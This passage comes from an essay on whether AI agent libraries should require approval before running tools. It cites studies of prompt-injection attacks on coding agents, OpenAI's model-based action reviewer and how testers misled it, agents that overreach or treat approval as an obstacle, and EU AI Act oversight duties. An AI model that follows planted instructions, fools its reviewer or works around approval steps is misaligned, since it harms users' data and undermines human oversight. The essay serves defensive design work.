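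Yao and colleagues cite developers' own explanations only for tool servers. The developer of the QGIS server, for example, expects the host to ask for approval. For libraries, Yao and colleagues infer the maintainers' reasoning from the design. Twelve of the 16 libraries offer an approval option or a hook, so they conclude that the maintainers deliberately leave approval to application developers. That explanation fits the other four libraries less well, because they offer neither.

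One argument for this division of labour is that a library has no screen. The same library may run behind a website, in a Slack bot or on a server, and it can't display a question until the developer has done a fair amount of work. That is a good reason not to make every library ask, but a library can still refuse without a screen, as the Claude Agent SDK does when the developer hasn't supplied a callback.

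Many agents also run with nobody present. If a job that tidies notes at 3 a.m. had to ask before each deletion, it would stall until someone answered. But the developer knows beforehand that the job deletes notes and can allow `delete_note` by name. Tools added to the server later would stay blocked.

A library that refuses by default protects users from tools that the developer never considered, but not from misuse of a tool that the developer allowed. For example, once the developer has allowed `delete_note`, the job can follow a planted instruction to delete the tax records.

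A library author can't tell which tools are harmful, either. One application's `delete_note` moves a draft to a bin for 30 days, while another's destroys the only copy of a contract. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that whether a command to delete every `.tmp` file in a folder is safe depends on the project and on how its owner works. The application developer should therefore decide, but that doesn't settle what the library should do when the developer hasn't decided. If the library runs the call by default, the decision has been made by the library author, who knows the least about the tool.

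A stronger objection is that people approve constant prompts without checking them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff reacted to the approval prompts in Codex. In its default mode, Codex can edit files and run local commands in a set folder, but must ask before doing anything else, including making routine network requests. Some users switched to a mode with no limits. A "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost anything. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. A strict default can therefore leave people less protected than a moderate one.

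These observations come from one company's product and concern approval prompts shown to users. With a library that refuses unapproved tools, the developer approves each tool once, so the user doesn't have to approve each call. An impatient developer can still allow every tool, but that choice is visible in the code.

### The case for a stricter default

Yao and colleagues appeal to fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should deny access until someone grants it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, arguing that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access, someone who needs it complains and the administrator fixes the mistake, whereas a failure to forbid access may go unnoticed for years because everything appears to work. In a large system, some items will always get too little thought, so it is safer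 if those items start out inaccessible.

This reasoning applies well to agent tools. A developer who forgets to allow `delete_note` discovers the mistake in the first test, but a missing approval requirement may go unnoticed until a customer reports a problem.

But Saltzer and Schroeder also held that protection must be easy enough to use routinely and correctly, and the Codex users who allowed every `python` command show what happens when it isn't. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Their subject was also simpler in one respect, because an administrator can usually list who needs which file. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance every permission an agent will need, since new steps emerge during the task. They are right about individual calls but less so about tools, because the developer usually knows which tools the agent has. The principle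 therefore gives clearer support for closing tools the developer hasn't considered than for asking before every call.

The other argument for a stricter default is that each party expects another to ask for approval. The library author leaves it to the application developer, who may never have noticed the setting. The server author leaves it to the host. Users who see no prompt may assume the application would ask about anything serious. Each expectation is reasonable, but together they allow the note to be deleted without anyone being asked.

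A library is well placed to break this circle because, unlike a tool server, it can check whether the developer configured an approver. It can't detect whether a tool's function asks a question itself, as one may in LlamaIndex. A library that refuses to run tools without an approver would block that tool until the developer allowed it, which is a minor inconvenience.

Yao and colleagues nevertheless begin their recommendations by advising application developers to configure approval. The advice is sound, but asking for approval by default would also cover developers who never read it.

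### What approval achieved in six coding agents

The value of a stricter default depends on how many bad calls an approver stops, and on how many good ones. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, skipping approval let more attacks succeed and more legitimate work get done, but the averages hide large differences between products:

| Coding agent | Task checks passed, approval on (%) | Task checks passed, approval skipped (%) | Attack effects, approval on (%) | Attack effects, approval skipped (%) |
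|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 95.4 | 96.2 | 81.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude Code | 94.6 | 93.8 | 43.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 94.6 | 96.9 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| gptme | 66.9 | 97.7 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen Code | 50.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | 60.8 | 93.1 | 1.7 | 86.7 |

In Gemini CLI, approval prevented nearly all of the attack effects and barely affected the agent's real work. In Qwen Code, it prevented all of them, but the agent then failed half of the checks on its real work. In Codex CLI, it made little difference to either the attack effects or the real work. All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, and the same reviewer, so much of the variation probably comes from which calls each product sends for approval. Besides turning approval on, someone therefore has to choose sensibly which calls it covers.

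The approver was a model, not a person, so the results don't show how well a human reviewer would do. They also leave out the delay that a real approval step causes.

The figures come from two programming tasks, which each agent attempted ten times in each setting. Together the tasks have 13 task checks and six attack checks, and five of the attack checks belong to one task. A different pair of tasks could give quite different percentages. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because attacks succeeded more often without approval in all six products.

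These are also finished products, with their own rules about which shell commands and file edits need approval. A library running a developer's `delete_note` function has no such rules. Product makers also start from a different default. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 40 coding agents and found 30 with a mode that skips some or all approvals. In 26 of these, the user has to turn that mode on. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that several coding tools run MCP calls without asking, because a product can ask before running shell commands but not before making MCP calls.

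Some of the other controls that Zhu and colleagues tested need no approver. In four products, a list of forbidden commands reduced attack effects from 41.7% to 1.3%, while the share of task checks passed rose from 94.6% to 99.8%. Blocking network access reduced attack effects from 57.1% to 0.8% across all six products, but the share of task checks passed fell from 90.9% to 66.4% because some of the work needed the network. Each control was tested on its own tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank the controls against approval. But they suggest that the developer of an unattended agent has better options than letting everything run.

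### A model as the approver

Automated review is an option between asking a person and asking nobody. OpenAI released one such system, Auto-review for Codex, in April 2026. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent evaluates it based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or denies it. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

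Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

```
10,000 actions
    9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review
      720 went to the reviewer
          713 approved
            7 denied
                4 continued by a safer route
                3 stopped and asked the user
```

With manual approval, users would have been asked 720 questions instead of three. A denial includes a reason, which often lets the agent find another way to do the work, and repeated denials end the run.

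The reviewer's 99% approval rate shows that it rarely gets in the way, but doesn't show that it is safe. To test safety, OpenAI used mostly synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, and 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data.

The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, so the rate for those added categories must be lower. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. But deletion is the main danger for the notes assistant, and a reviewer might well consider one lost note minor.

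OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. The reviewer receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't catch harm done inside. OpenAI also doesn't rely on it against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

Wang and colleagues raise more basic objections. An attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the reviewer with the same text. A rule that permits reading only in `/project` needs no interpretation, whereas a model has to predict whether reading a system's password file will help to fix a website. Some decisions also depend on facts the user never mentioned, such as the importance of their tax records, and a better model won't necessarily infer them.

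They also argued from industry practice, since none of the 21 products they reviewed in April 2026 left safety decisions to a model alone. That argument is already weaker, because Qwen Code now uses a model as the reviewer by default, as does Claude Code on several plans. The objections about missing information and shared weaknesses still apply.

Automated review would be awkward as a library's default. OpenAI's reviewer had to examine only about 7% of actions because a sandbox contained the rest. A library that calls the developer's functions directly doesn't sandbox them, so the reviewer would have to examine every call, or the developer would again have to list the tools that matter. Someone also has to choose the reviewing model, pay for it and accept that it will read the user's data. Automated review makes more sense as an option, particularly for jobs that run when no person is available.

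### Five defaults in three settings

Suppose a developer first tries the notes assistant in a coding notebook, where they run code piece by piece and see the output underneath. They then put the assistant on a website for customers, and finally add a nightly job that removes old drafts. The table shows what goes wrong under five defaults if the developer hasn't configured approval.

| Default | Coding notebook | Web application | Nightly job |
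|---|---|---|---|
| Run the call | The developer sees a bad deletion only afterwards | Customers can lose notes without being asked | A mistake can repeat until morning |
| Ask a person | Little, if the library can print a question | The run stalls because no page shows the question | The run stalls because nobody is there |
| Refuse if no approver is configured | Deletion fails until the developer allows it | Deletion fails in the first test | Drafts pile up, perhaps unnoticed |
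| Decide by tool annotation | Unlabelled functions trigger needless questions | Mislabelled tools run, and other calls stall | Mislabelled tools run, and unlabelled reads stall |
| Make the developer choose first | The program won't start until each tool has a setting | The same | The same, and tools added later need a rule |

Running the call without asking is most convenient in the notebook, where the developer is watching and the notes are probably test data. When the same code moves to the website, the developer isn't watching and the notes are real, but nothing prompts the developer to reconsider the default. Asking by default works when someone is at the keyboard, but it fails in the two settings where an approval step takes the most work to build.

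Refusing is more consistent because the deletion fails in all three settings. The developer can fix this by allowing the tool or supplying an approver, but the error has to be visible. If the library reports the failure only to the model, the nightly job may finish normally and leave the old drafts in place for weeks.

Annotations would spare users some questions without the developer's help, but server authors have to supply them and often don't. Annotations also don't help when there is no screen on which to ask, because the library must still either ask or refuse when a tool is labelled destructive.

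With the last default, the library checks the settings before the model receives any request:

```
agent = Agent(tools=[list_notes, delete_note])

Error: no approval setting for list_notes, delete_note.
Choose "run", "ask" or "refuse" for each tool.
```

Requiring the developer to choose a setting for each tool addresses the arguments for both defaults, because the developer keeps the decision ("off") but can't overlook it ("on"). The developer writes a few extra words per tool, and users are asked only what the developer chose to ask. If the developer chooses "ask" without supplying an approver, the library can also report that before the program starts.

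Requiring developers to choose a setting also has weaknesses. They may copy `"run"` from the manual without thinking, just as they can copy `"never"` from OpenAI's examples for remote MCP servers. Developers of an agent with 80 tools need a way to set whole groups at once, which brings back broad permissions. A tool server can also add tools after the startup check, while the agent is running, and the library would have to refuse those tools until the developer has chosen a setting.

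For a new library, it still looks best to require developers to choose whether tools need approval, and to refuse calls to tools that appear later. If a developer hasn't chosen, the program fails early, when the developer can fix it. In an established library, this change would break nearly every existing program, so maintainers would have reason to start with a warning and make it an error in a later major version.

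### Who answers for a default under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. An agent that screens job applications would be high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists that use, but the notes assistant probably would not be.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and stop it safely. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must help them stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the provider can build them in or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Article 14 doesn't require approval before each tool call, so an approval step is one of several ways to comply. If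 people approve every prompt without reading it, the provider may struggle to show that the oversight is effective.

This duty falls on the provider of the finished system, whatever the library's default. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a company that turns a general-purpose agent into an applicant-screening system becomes that system's provider. The original vendor must then cooperate, which includes disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail. The vendor doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

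Article 25 also requires suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. A vendor of a hosted agent service could fall under this rule. The rule exempts anyone who offers tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. All 16 libraries in Yao and colleagues' survey are open source, so their developers would generally not need such an agreement with the application's provider.

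Publishing the whole application as open source wouldn't remove the provider's duty of oversight. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, in Article 2(12), but it doesn't cover high-risk systems.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 25 applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed both. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also adds fines for breaking the cooperation and supplier rules in Article 25.

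The European Commission's text of *Recital 89* encourages developers of open-source components to adopt common documentation practices, so that companies further along the supply chain get the information they need. The Act does not require them to do so. For an agent library, that information would include what happens to a tool call when the developer using the library hasn't configured anything. Several vendors' approval guides leave this out.
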